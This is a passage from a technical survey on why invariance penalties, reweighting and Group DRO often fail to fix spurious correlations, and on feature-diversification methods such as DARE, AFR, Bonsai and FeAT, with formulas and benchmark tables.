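Under the conditions of this analysis, the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties both start at the fourth power, but their coefficients differ. IRMv1's coefficient is the average, across environments, of the squared link between the feature and the label. V-REx's is the variance of that link across environments, provided that a score of zero gives the same loss in each one. In Colored MNIST's two training environments, colour's links are 0.8 and 0.6, and shape's are both 0.5. IRMv1's coefficients are therefore 0.5 for colour and 0.25 for shape, and V-REx's are 0.01 and zero. IRMv1 thus restrains even a perfectly stable feature near zero, which agrees with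 Chen and colleagues' first result. The analysis does not explain why V-REx also failed from random weights in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

MLDG and a related method, Fish, are exceptions because they reward gradients that point the same way in different environments. In the model, this reward can make a feature grow more readily than under ERM if the feature's link with the label is similar in every environment. A strong reward can also make training unstable, because it may amplify other directions.

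Wang and colleagues tested the theory on features supplied as separate inputs, using the simple model and ReLU networks, and ran an additional experiment on MNIST. The results broadly matched the theory's predictions. Quadratic penalties removed the spurious feature at a finite strength, quartic penalties shrank it gradually, IRM behaved erratically at high strengths, and Group DRO left some of the spurious feature in place.

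Methods that match features across environments can suppress a core feature when the penalty is strong and samples are small. With 256 examples per environment, chance differences made the stable core feature look sensitive to the environment. At a penalty strength of 100, the resulting restraint on that feature was about 2.9, compared with 0.2 from the usual penalty on large weights. With 8,192 examples, the restraint from matching was 0.05.

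The theory describes the solution that training converges to when the model can already represent the features. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out how a network discovers features, so their analysis cannot show whether a network would learn to detect the shape of a truck or compute an XOR of two bits.

### The cost of finding an invariant rule

Even if an objective has the right solution, finding it may take too much computation. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a set of environments has a non-trivial invariant linear predictor. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this in every case. The problem remains NP-hard when the data determine the right answer uniquely, and when all the other candidates vary greatly between environments.

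That result concerns the hardest cases, whereas Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied problems drawn at random. In each problem, a single core direction is hidden among many inputs. An exhaustive search can find this direction from a moderate number of examples, but the search takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that came close to the core direction would also solve another problem, which the proof assumes is hard on average. Two environments are enough for the construction, so the difficulty does not come from a shortage of environments. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the other problem is hard, which Zhou and colleagues motivate by known hard problems but do not derive from them.

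In their experiments with 20 inputs, four of which were core features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. These problems resemble the hard family but do not reproduce it.

Both theories describe selecting features from a list of inputs. They could explain why no penalty works reliably on every dataset, but probably not why penalties fail on the standard benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues list several conditions under which fast methods work, such as a spurious feature whose correlation with the label clearly changes between environments. They suggest that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly satisfy this condition, while the shifts in DomainBed may be too subtle.

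Their second main result is that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. If a spurious feature is related to the label in the same way in every environment, it can't be identified as spurious, however much data is collected from them. In a linear model with Gaussian data, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between environments, so doubling the difference cuts the number to a quarter. Their general condition for identifying the core features requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, the same threshold as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem.

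The image experiments only partly fit this account. On Colored MNIST, greater diversity raised IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%, but ERM's also rose, from 54% to 76%, so IRM's lead hardly changed. IRM led by seven points even when colour was linked to the label in the same way in every environment. The penalty could not distinguish the spurious feature in that case, so this lead must come from something else, such as a general restraint on confidence.

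### Why penalties might still help with noisy labels

The best theoretical case for these methods is based on how they limit a model's confidence. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that wrong labels in the training data make ERM rely more on spurious features, and that IRM and V-REx should resist this effect.

The argument compares two ways to fit every training example. A classifier based on the core feature has to memorise the examples with wrong labels. A classifier based on the spurious feature also has to memorise the examples in which that feature is misleading. If the spurious feature agrees with the true label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the second classifier has to memorise

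$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

more examples than the first. With 1,000 examples and 99% agreement, that is 10 extra examples when all labels are correct, but only 5 when a quarter are wrong. Noise therefore reduces the advantage of learning the core feature. In simulations with a linear classifier, ERM classified the minority groups almost perfectly without noise and did much worse as noise increased. Collecting more data reduced the damage.

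IRMv1 discourages memorisation because it can reverse the gradient on an example. For a single example with a positive label and score $\phi$, the IRMv1 gradient is the ERM gradient multiplied by

$$1-2\lambda\,\phi\,\big(1-\sigma(\phi)\big)\big(1-\phi\,\sigma(\phi)\big).$$

At $\lambda=100$ this factor is negative for scores between about 0.01 and 1.26, so training pushes the score back down. The formula treats one example as a whole environment, whereas in real training the penalty squares the average slope across an environment, and the slopes of different examples can cancel. The same reversal holds back a newly initialised network, so it causes both IRMv1's resistance to noise and its difficulty in learning features.

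The predicted advantage appeared on Colored MNIST. ERM did about as well as the OOD methods when few labels were wrong, but IRM and V-REx did better than ERM as the share of wrong labels grew. After 20,000 training steps with 25% label noise, IRM and V-REx had memorised few of the wrong labels, while ERM and Group DRO had memorised many.

The advantage did not carry over to photographs. The next table shows worst-group accuracy after changing 10% of the training labels. Here the training data form two environments, one with twice as many minority examples as the other.

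| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| CelebA | 65.4% | 62.4% | 69.9% |

V-REx led and IRM trailed on both datasets. When each of the four groups formed its own environment instead, ERM beat both methods on both. On four DomainBed datasets with noisy labels, IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM, and Mixup did best.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* offers several explanations. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorise wrong labels. The spurious feature may also be no easier to learn than the core feature, since gender is probably harder to recognise than hair colour. The strength of the correlation differed by less than two percentage points between the two environments in the table, compared with ten in Colored MNIST, so comparing the environments gave little evidence of which feature was unstable.

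## How reweighting and robust linear methods act through the final layer

Unlike the invariance penalties, reweighting and Group DRO change only how much each training example counts. This can have little effect on a large network, because the weights control the trade-off between errors on different groups, and there is no trade-off if the network can fit every example.

### Why the weights lose their effect

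Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random initialisation. The 82% figure is somewhat inflated because each of those models was a majority vote of nine networks.

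The logistic loss explains the result. Once an example has a large margin $m$ (its score, counted as positive if the prediction is right), its loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying the loss by a weight $q$ gives

$$q\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln q)},$$

so a higher weight has the same effect as a smaller margin. In Waterbirds, the 62-fold weight on each waterbird on land amounts to subtracting $\ln 62\approx4.1$ from its margin. This matters while scores are small. But when a network can separate the classes, larger scores always reduce the loss, so the scores keep growing while the difference stays at 4.1.

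For example, suppose a classifier with score $wx+b$ is trained on a positive example at $x=1$ and a negative one at $x=-1$. If the positive example has weight $q$ and $w$ is large, the best $b$ is $\tfrac12\ln q$, which puts the boundary between the classes at $-\ln q/(2w)$. With $q=62$, the boundary is at $-0.21$ when $w=10$ and at $-0.10$ when $w=20$. As $w$ grows, the boundary approaches the midpoint, $x=0$, where unweighted training would also put it. This is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples of both classes, and it depends on the examples' positions but not on their weights.

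This also suggests which remedies should work. A penalty on large weights limits how large $w$ can grow, so the example weights should keep some effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, sets no such limit, so it should not preserve their effect. Removing examples can move the boundary because it changes which points are nearest to it. Byrd and Lipton's experiments agreed with all three predictions. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

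The weights can take a long time to lose their effect. In the example, $w$ grows only with the logarithm of training time. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the most extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. Reweighting can therefore still make a difference in ordinary fine-tuning.

### The general result and its conditions

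*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains Byrd and Lipton's finding. Group DRO is harder to analyse because its weights change during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers it by studying generalised reweighting, the class of all methods that repeatedly assign weights to the examples and take a step to reduce the weighted loss. This class includes ERM.

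The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Reweighting the examples changes the combination, but the parameters can still move only in directions that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable setting of the parameters fits all the examples. Any reweighting method that brings the training error to zero therefore reaches the same solution as ERM from the same starting point. With a small enough learning rate, the error is guaranteed to reach zero if every example's weight converges to a positive value.

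For classification with the logistic loss, every method converges to the maximum-margin direction under the same conditions. For neural networks, Zhai and colleagues proved, only for squared loss, that the outputs of ERM and generalised reweighting become equal as the width goes to infinity. With the logistic loss, the parameters of an unregularised network grow without limit, and the linear approximation used in the proof no longer holds.

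A penalty on the parameters changes a network's outputs much only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. With squared loss, if the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the outputs of a very wide network differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In a demonstration with six handwritten digits, ERM, reweighting and Group DRO reached the same solution with a penalty strength of 0.1 and different ones with a strength of 10.

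These theorems show that reweighting can fail even to change how a classifier combines features it already has, which is an easier task than improving the features. The networks in the theorems are so wide that their features barely change during training, so the results can't show whether reweighting improves the features of an ordinary network.

A loss that falls off as $1/m$ instead of $e^{-m}$ can avoid the problem. In the example above, the best boundary then stays near $-0.77$ however large $w$ becomes, because the weight changes the ratio between the two margins instead of adding a fixed amount. Zhai and colleagues list such losses as one possible remedy, along with more training data, better pretrained starting points and losses that require larger margins for small groups.

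### Larger models can do worse on the smallest groups

Reweighting can also work better in a smaller model. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different widths on CelebA, giving each group equal total weight. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and was wrong on 25.6% of test images in its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit all the data were wrong on more than 60%, although their average accuracy was higher.

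In their Waterbirds experiment, they kept the features of a pretrained network fixed, passed them through random projections, and trained only a linear classifier on the result. With 90 projections, the worst-group error was 26.6%. With enough projections to fit every training image, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%. Increasing the classifier's capacity was therefore enough to raise worst-group error.

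They attribute this to a preference for solutions that memorise few examples, much as in the earlier argument about wrong labels. A model that relies on the background has to memorise only the small groups, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to recognise. Simulations supported this explanation, because larger models did worse on the small groups only when the spurious feature was informative enough and the groups were unequal enough.

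Discarding images from the large groups changes how many images the classifier must memorise, but giving the small groups more weight does not. When discarding left less than 5% of the data, a large model trained on it did about as well as a small model trained on all the data with reweighting.

### Why Group DRO needs regularisation

The worst-group accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues measured in their original Group DRO study show the same dependence on fitting the training data.

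| Method and regularisation | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds, test | CelebA, training | CelebA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard | 100.0% | 76.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| ERM, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
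| Group DRO, early stopping | 74.2% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Under standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both fit the worst group's training images almost perfectly, and most of their errors on that group appear only at test time. The strong penalty, 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, prevented a perfect fit. ERM then made training errors in the smallest groups, while Group DRO kept those groups accurate. Regularisation alone therefore made ERM worse, but it helped Group DRO because the objective could now affect which groups had the errors.

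The theory doesn't fit every result. Group DRO beat ERM by almost 17 points on Waterbirds even under standard settings, perhaps because training stopped long before the limit the theorems describe. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help Group DRO, but early stopping raised its worst-group accuracy to 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

### Domain-adjusted regression

If the features are already good, one can keep them fixed and look for a better linear classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues designed domain-adjusted regression (DARE) to do this using only the training environments, unlike their refit, which uses test data.

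DARE assumes that each environment distorts the same underlying features differently. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 2 in photographs and 4 in sketches, and the label depends on how many standard deviations the feature's value is from its average in that environment. The best weight on the feature is then twice as large in photographs as in sketches. An invariance method would tend to drop the feature because of this difference. DARE instead divides the feature by its standard deviation in each environment, so the same weight works in both.

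With many features, the same operation is called whitening. It rescales and mixes the features so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. If $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are the mean and covariance of the frozen features in environment $e$, and there are $k$ classes, DARE solves

$$\min_{\beta}\;\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf{1}\;\text{ for every } e .$$

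The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so the constraint requires the classifier to give every class the same probability at each environment's mean. Full whitening would also subtract the mean, which is unknown for the test environment, but under the constraint this would not change the prediction. The test environment's covariance is also unknown, so DARE uses the average of the whitening matrices from training. In the example, the average of 1/2 and 1/4 is 0.375, which is equivalent to assuming a standard deviation of about 2.7.

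The theory assumes that the label depends on the underlying features in the same way everywhere, and that each environment stretches those features along fixed axes, possibly rotates them, and shifts their mean. An imaginary opponent sees the classifier and the guessed covariance, then chooses the worst possible test environment. The opponent may shift the mean up to an overall limit, and may vary the features freely in directions where the training means differed. In other directions, the error in the guessed covariance must be small enough that the true prediction rule still beats always predicting zero. The extent to which this error can mix the two sets of directions is also limited. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that no other linear predictor has a lower worst-case error under these rules. The guarantee is for squared error, measured on the log-odds for classification, so it doesn't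 directly bound the number of misclassified images.

Measurements on real features gave the assumptions some support. Whitening raised the average similarity between the environments' best classifiers from at most 0.44 to at least 0.59 on VLCS, and to about 0.90 on PACS. The guessed whitening matrix was usually close to the one computed from test images, but sketches in PACS were the clearest exception.

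### IRM and Group DRO on frozen features

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared DARE with three other ways of fitting a linear classifier to the same ERM features, and with ERM itself. "Reweighted ERM" gives every environment the same total weight, whatever its size. The table shows accuracy in unseen environments, averaged over each dataset.

| Classifier | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
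| ERM | 66.0% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 40.1% |
| IRM | 67.0% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 42.0% |
| Group DRO | 67.3% | 84.1% | 78.1% | 40.2% |
| Reweighted ERM | 67.0% | 84.0% | 78.1% | 41.9% |
| DARE | 69.2% | 84.9% | 77.7% | 42.4% |

IRM beats ERM on three of the four datasets and Group DRO beats it on all four, though some gains are tiny. In the original DomainBed tests, which trained the whole network, both methods did much worse than ERM on DomainNet. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that these methods either learn worse features or are harder to optimise in a deep network, and that their benefits probably come from a better linear classifier.

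Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded, however, that most of IRM's gain comes from giving the environments equal weight, so the invariance penalty may not be what helps. Reweighted ERM does almost exactly as well as IRM on three datasets and better on VLCS, and IRM's accuracy tended to fall as its penalty became stronger. Reweighting may have worked here because they stopped training before the weights could lose their effect. They stopped once validation accuracy no longer improved, and it usually peaked within the first five epochs.

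DARE has the highest average accuracy on three datasets, but its largest lead over ERM is 3.2 points. Refitting the final layer with labelled test data raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points, so DARE achieves only a small part of the gain the features could support. Removing either DARE's whitening or its constraint lowered accuracy in most cases.

### Why last-layer retraining helps on imbalanced data

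DFR balances the groups in the held-out data, which requires group labels. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer could raise worst-group accuracy even when the groups in the held-out data were as imbalanced as those in the training set. They called this a "free lunch". In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested two explanations for this result.

Their initial hypothesis involved neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class average late in training. Large groups dominate that average, so the original final layer would fit them well and the small ones poorly. Held-out examples wouldn't have collapsed this way, so training a new layer on them might produce a maximum-margin boundary that treats the groups more fairly.

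The experiments contradicted each step. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The spread of the training features stayed within a factor of ten of the spread of the held-out features. The new layer was still some way from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin in the held-out data predicted that group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

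Hill and colleagues then varied the group balance in both the training and the held-out data, from small groups a twentieth the size of the large ones to groups of equal size. They kept the amount of data constant and also trained the comparison ERM networks on the held-out examples. Retraining substantially improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were more balanced than the training data. Networks with a retrained final layer also had about the same worst-group accuracy as ERM networks trained entirely on data as balanced as the held-out set. This suggests that imbalance in the original training data did little harm to the features.

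They also report correlations between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and retrained networks, which averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments but were as low as 0.35 in one CelebA setting. These correlations are weaker evidence than the direct comparison, because better-balanced training data could also improve the features.

The earlier "free lunch" came from how the data were balanced. On CelebA and CivilComments, LaBonte and co-workers had balanced the classes during ERM training by sampling the rarer class more often. This lowers worst-group accuracy on those datasets, so retraining the final layer had more room to improve it. On Waterbirds, they had used validation data that were more balanced than the training set. When Hill and colleagues used held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set and did not balance the classes, retraining made no clear difference or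 did harm. They do not establish exactly how better balance changes the weights on core and spurious features.

### Automatic feature reweighting

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Shikai Qiu, Izmailov and others proposed in 2023, improves the balance without group labels for the retraining data. It retrains the last layer on held-out data from the training distribution and gives example $i$ a weight proportional to

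$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability the ERM network gave the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class, and $\gamma$ sets how much extra weight goes to examples the network got wrong. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 for a waterbird on water and 0.20 for a waterbird on land. With $\gamma=5$, the second image gets $e^{3.9}\approx49$ times the weight of the first. With $\gamma=0$, the weights only balance the classes.

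AFR gives small groups more weight because the ERM network does worse on them, so Hill and colleagues regard it as an implicit form of group balancing. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, found supporting evidence on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the share of small-group images rose with the loss. They also point out that AFR still needs group labels on validation data to choose settings such as $\gamma$. Their method balances high-loss with low-loss examples and chooses its settings using environments inferred from the network's errors.

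### How much weight the rare class needs

AFR relies on weights, which have little lasting effect when a classifier can separate the data. In retraining, however, the linear layer often can't fit every held-out example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the best weight for this intermediate case, where the number of features $d$ is smaller than the number of retraining examples $n$ but not negligible compared with it.

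In their model, the features of each class follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and the classifier minimises a weighted squared loss. Let $\pi_+$ be the share of the rarer class, $\pi_-$ the share of the other and $\delta=d/n$. As $d$ and $n$ grow together, the weight on the rarer class that makes both error rates equal is

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\Big(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}.$$

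The first term is the usual choice, which gives both classes the same total weight. The second corrects for limited data. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the examples, the usual weight is 4. The formula gives 5 when there are ten examples per feature and 7 when there are five. The formula no longer applies once $\delta$ reaches $2\pi_+$, here 0.4, when the rarer class has only half as many examples as there are features. Beyond that point, no finite weight makes the error rates equal. Stromberg and colleagues also proved that $\tilde\rho$ minimises the larger of the two error rates, provided that raising the weight always lowers the rarer class's error and raises the other's, as it did in their simulations.

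Contrary to the earlier advice, reweighting works better than discarding examples in this model. When the smaller class makes up 20% of the data, there are five examples per feature, and each class average is two standard deviations from the midpoint, the formulas give an error of about 5.5% for both classes with the best weight. The error is 9.1% after cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller, because fewer examples are left for estimating each feature's weight. Discarding is the better choice in the large models above because weighting loses its effect there.

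Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula by retraining the last layer of an image network on CelebA, with straight hair as the rarer class, and on unequal numbers of trucks and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. The smallest samples would have fallen far outside the formula's range if they had counted every feature, so they counted only the directions needed to capture 99% of the variance, three for CelebA and two for CIFAR-10. With 20 retraining images, the resulting weights gave a lower error for the worse class than the usual weights did. The formula didn't predict the best weight exactly on CelebA, and they acknowledge that their way of counting directions is a heuristic. Their model also has no spurious feature, so it doesn't cover how to weight groups such as those in Waterbirds.

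## Training methods that aim for a wider set of features

A new final layer can only use features that the extractor already provides, and ERM does little to make the extractor learn more than the training task needs. Several methods therefore aim to train the extractor on a wider set of features first and choose among them later. These methods assume that a single training run misses useful features, and combining several runs can test this assumption.

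### Combining the features of several training runs

In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2023) trained copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They concatenated the copies' feature vectors and fitted a linear classifier on the result, either for ImageNet itself or for another dataset. The other datasets included iNaturalist, which contains images of plants and animals, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs from 10 and 100 classes.

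| Feature extractor | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 24 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| One wider ResNet-50 | 94 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% | 90.9% |
| Four branches trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% | 90.6% |
| Four copies trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 93.1% |
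| Ten copies trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 93.8% |

Four separately trained copies of a network beat a wider network of the same size by only 0.6 points on ImageNet, but by 9.2 points on iNaturalist and 5.5 on CIFAR-100. Each run evidently missed features that other runs found, and those features helped much more on the new tasks than on ImageNet.

The network with four branches has the same architecture as the four separate copies and gives the linear classifier just as many features, but it scores 4.7 points lower on iNaturalist. When Zhang and Bottou fitted a classifier to each branch alone, one branch reached 74.3% on ImageNet and the others 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%. Gradient starvation would predict this imbalance. The four-branch network still beats a single ResNet-50 by four points on iNaturalist, so part of the advantage of four copies over one may come from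 having more features to fit.

Zhang and Bottou explain the pattern with a definition. For an extractor $\phi$ and a distribution $P$, let

$$C_P(\phi)=\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(w^\top\phi(x),y)\big]$$

be the lowest loss that a linear classifier on those features can reach. One extractor adds something to another if joining the two lowers this loss. If both have already reached the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, joining them cannot lower it further, so neither adds anything. On another distribution, the same two extractors may add a great deal to each other.

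For example, suppose the bird and the background both predict the label perfectly in training. One run's extractor outputs only the bird, and another's only the background. Joining their outputs doesn't improve accuracy on the training distribution. If the background later stops predicting the label, a refitted classifier scores 50% with the background alone and 100% with both.

Other experiments suggest that training discards features. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. The penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 linear classifier trained on the same features from 49.7% to 29.2%. They then combined five snapshots from a single training run with a high learning rate, and tested them with one or five examples of each new class. The snapshots did about as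 well as five separate runs, so the single run had found a variety of features and then lost some of them.

Fine-tuning can also undo the benefit. On iNaturalist, fine-tuning a single ResNet-50 gave 64.2% accuracy, and fine-tuning four copies joined into one network gave 64.5%. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned each copy separately, froze all four and fitted one linear classifier on top, accuracy rose to 68.4%.

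### Bonsai

Bonsai, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the errors of one network to direct the training of the next, rather than relying on random seeds to vary the features.

1. Train a network with ERM, and divide the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network from random weights to minimise the average loss on whichever of the two groups is worse off. For any further round, divide the examples again by the new network's errors and add the two resulting groups to the list.
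3. Train a final network that has one extractor and a separate linear layer for each earlier network. Each layer must reproduce the predictions of its own earlier network, so the shared extractor needs the features behind all of them.

Zhang and colleagues call the first two steps discovery and the last one synthesis. They then train a classifier on the resulting extractor with ERM or an OOD method, and usually keep the extractor frozen.

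Colored MNIST shows why discovery can work. An ERM network that relies on colour classifies 85% of the pooled training examples correctly and 15% incorrectly. Colour always predicts the right label in the first group and the wrong one in the second, so a network that uses colour in either direction has a high loss on one of the groups. Shape predicts the right label 75% of the time in both groups, so the new network does best if it relies on shape.

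Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the dataset in which shape predicts the label better than colour, so ERM learns shape before colour rather than after it. A method that relies only on the second feature it learns scored 70.9% on the original dataset but 51.0% on this version. V-REx on frozen Bonsai features scored 69.9% on the original and 84.0% on this version, because Bonsai's synthesis step keeps the features from every round.

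On the original Colored MNIST, Bonsai's main benefit was reliability. IRMv1 and V-REx both scored 69.9% on frozen Bonsai features, at most one percentage point more than after the best amount of ERM training, but that amount is hard to find without the test data. Methods that had done badly gained much more. IGA, for example, rose from 50.7% to 70.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Bonsai on the WILDS tissue slides. The next table gives accuracy on the unseen hospital when the final layer was trained with ERM and the hyperparameters were tuned on data from the training hospitals. The rows for several seeds come from Zhang and Bottou, who used the same set-up.

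| Features | Accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| One ERM network | 66.6% | 9.8 |
| Five ERM networks with different seeds | 75.0% | 2.7 |
| Twenty ERM networks with different seeds | 76.5% | 0.5 |
| Bonsai with two discovery rounds | 78.2% | 2.6 |
| Bonsai with three discovery rounds | 72.9% | 5.3 |

Two directed rounds did slightly better than twenty undirected runs. A third round made the results worse, probably because its features were poor. The network from that round scored only 61.8% by itself, and the final extractor had to represent its features too. Invariance penalties made almost no difference once the features were fixed. On the features from two rounds, IRMv1 scored 78.0% and V-REx 77.9%.

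Contrary to what Rosenfeld and colleagues had suggested, Zhang and colleagues concluded that ERM features are not rich enough on this dataset, because IRMv1 and V-REx scored only about 70% on frozen ERM features. But they fitted the final layers without data from the new hospital. Chen and colleagues later refitted the final layer on a random part of the combined training and test images, and measured 95.1% with ERM features and 95.2% with Bonsai features. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because closely related images can fall on both sides of a random split, but they give no sign that ERM had missed anything a linear classifier needs. Bonsai seems to have made it easier to find a good final layer using only data from the training hospitals, a real advantage that a refit with test data cannot measure.

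### Feature augmented training

Bonsai trains several complete networks and then has to merge them. Chen and colleagues proposed feature augmented training (FeAT), which keeps improving one extractor and uses less computation than Bonsai.

Each round $k$ starts with a new, randomly initialised final layer $w_k$ on top of the current extractor $\phi$. After the round, the method sorts the training examples into a set $A_k$ that the classifier got wrong and a set $R_k$ that it got right. With $A_0$ for the whole training set and $L_D$ for the average loss on a set $D$, round $k$ minimises

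$$\max_{0\le i<k} L_{A_i}(w_k\circ\phi)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}L_{R_i}(w_i\circ\phi).$$

The maximum pushes the new classifier to do well on both the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong and the training set as a whole. The sum preserves old features by requiring each earlier final layer, which stays fixed, to keep working on the examples it used to get right. The extractor therefore cannot simply overwrite the features that layer uses. At the end, the method averages the final layers, although an OOD method can train a new one instead.

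Storing every set and every final layer takes a lot of memory, so in their experiments Chen and colleagues used a lighter version that keeps only those from the latest round. This version took 101 minutes to train on the tissue slides, compared with 56 for ERM and 215 for Bonsai.

The method needs a stopping rule because a later round can destroy what an earlier one learned. The full version stops training when a new round's accuracy on the training set falls below a threshold. For the lighter version on Colored MNIST, Chen and colleagues added the new classifier's training accuracy to the retention accuracy, which is the share of retained examples that the old classifier still classifies correctly. They stopped when the sum fell below 130% and discarded the last round. In the modified dataset below, shape predicts the label better than colour.

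| Dataset and round | Training accuracy | Retention accuracy | Sum | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, round 1 | 85.1% | – | – | 11.1% |
| Original, round 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 160.0% | 70.6% |
| Original, round 3 (discarded) | 84.9% | 43.8% | 128.8% | 10.1% |
| Modified, round 1 | 88.6% | – | – | 73.5% |
| Modified, round 2 | 74.3% | 85.9% | 160.2% | 17.3% |
| Modified, round 3 | 86.1% | 48.1% | 134.1% | 85.4% |
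| Modified, round 4 (discarded) | 77.3% | 29.1% | 106.4% | 12.5% |

Judging by the test accuracies, the classifier seems to alternate between using colour and shape from one round to the next. After round 2 on the original dataset, the new classifier uses shape while the old one still classifies most of its examples correctly, so the extractor encodes both features.

The rule leaves little room for error in choosing the threshold. A threshold of 128% would have accepted the harmful third round on the original dataset, and one of 135% would have discarded the best round on the modified dataset. Both sums depend only on training data, but these results don't show how to choose the threshold for a new dataset.

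### How much FeAT improves the features

Chen and colleagues extended their comparison on frozen ERM features to Bonsai and FeAT features. The table gives test accuracy on both versions of Colored MNIST. A network trained without the colour cue scores 72.0% on the original and 86.6% on the modified version.

| Objective for the final layer | Original, ERM features | Original, Bonsai | Original, FeAT | Modified, ERM features | Modified, Bonsai | Modified, FeAT |
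|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% | 76.1% |
| IRMv1 | 59.8% | 70.3% | 70.6% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| V-REx | 66.0% | 70.3% | 70.8% | 81.2% | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| Fishr | 67.7% | 68.8% | 70.6% | 82.2% | 84.2% | 84.3% |

With the best objective in the table for each extractor, FeAT features beat ERM features by 3.1 points on the original version and 2.5 on the modified one. With IRMv1, FeAT features come close to the best possible score on the original version and lead by 10.8 points, but this gap exaggerates the difference between the features. Fishr reaches 67.7% with the same ERM features, so a linear layer on them can score at least that much, and most of IRMv1's shortfall must come from how it fits the layer.

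Freezing the features also puts ERM at a disadvantage compared with normal practice. When IRMv1 could keep changing the ERM features, it scored only 3.3 points lower on the original version than it did with frozen FeAT features. Chen and colleagues did not refit on balanced data for this dataset, which would have been a more direct test.

A wider set of features helps only if the final layer uses it well. Training the final layer with ERM on FeAT features gives 17.3% accuracy on the original version, because the classifier still relies on colour.

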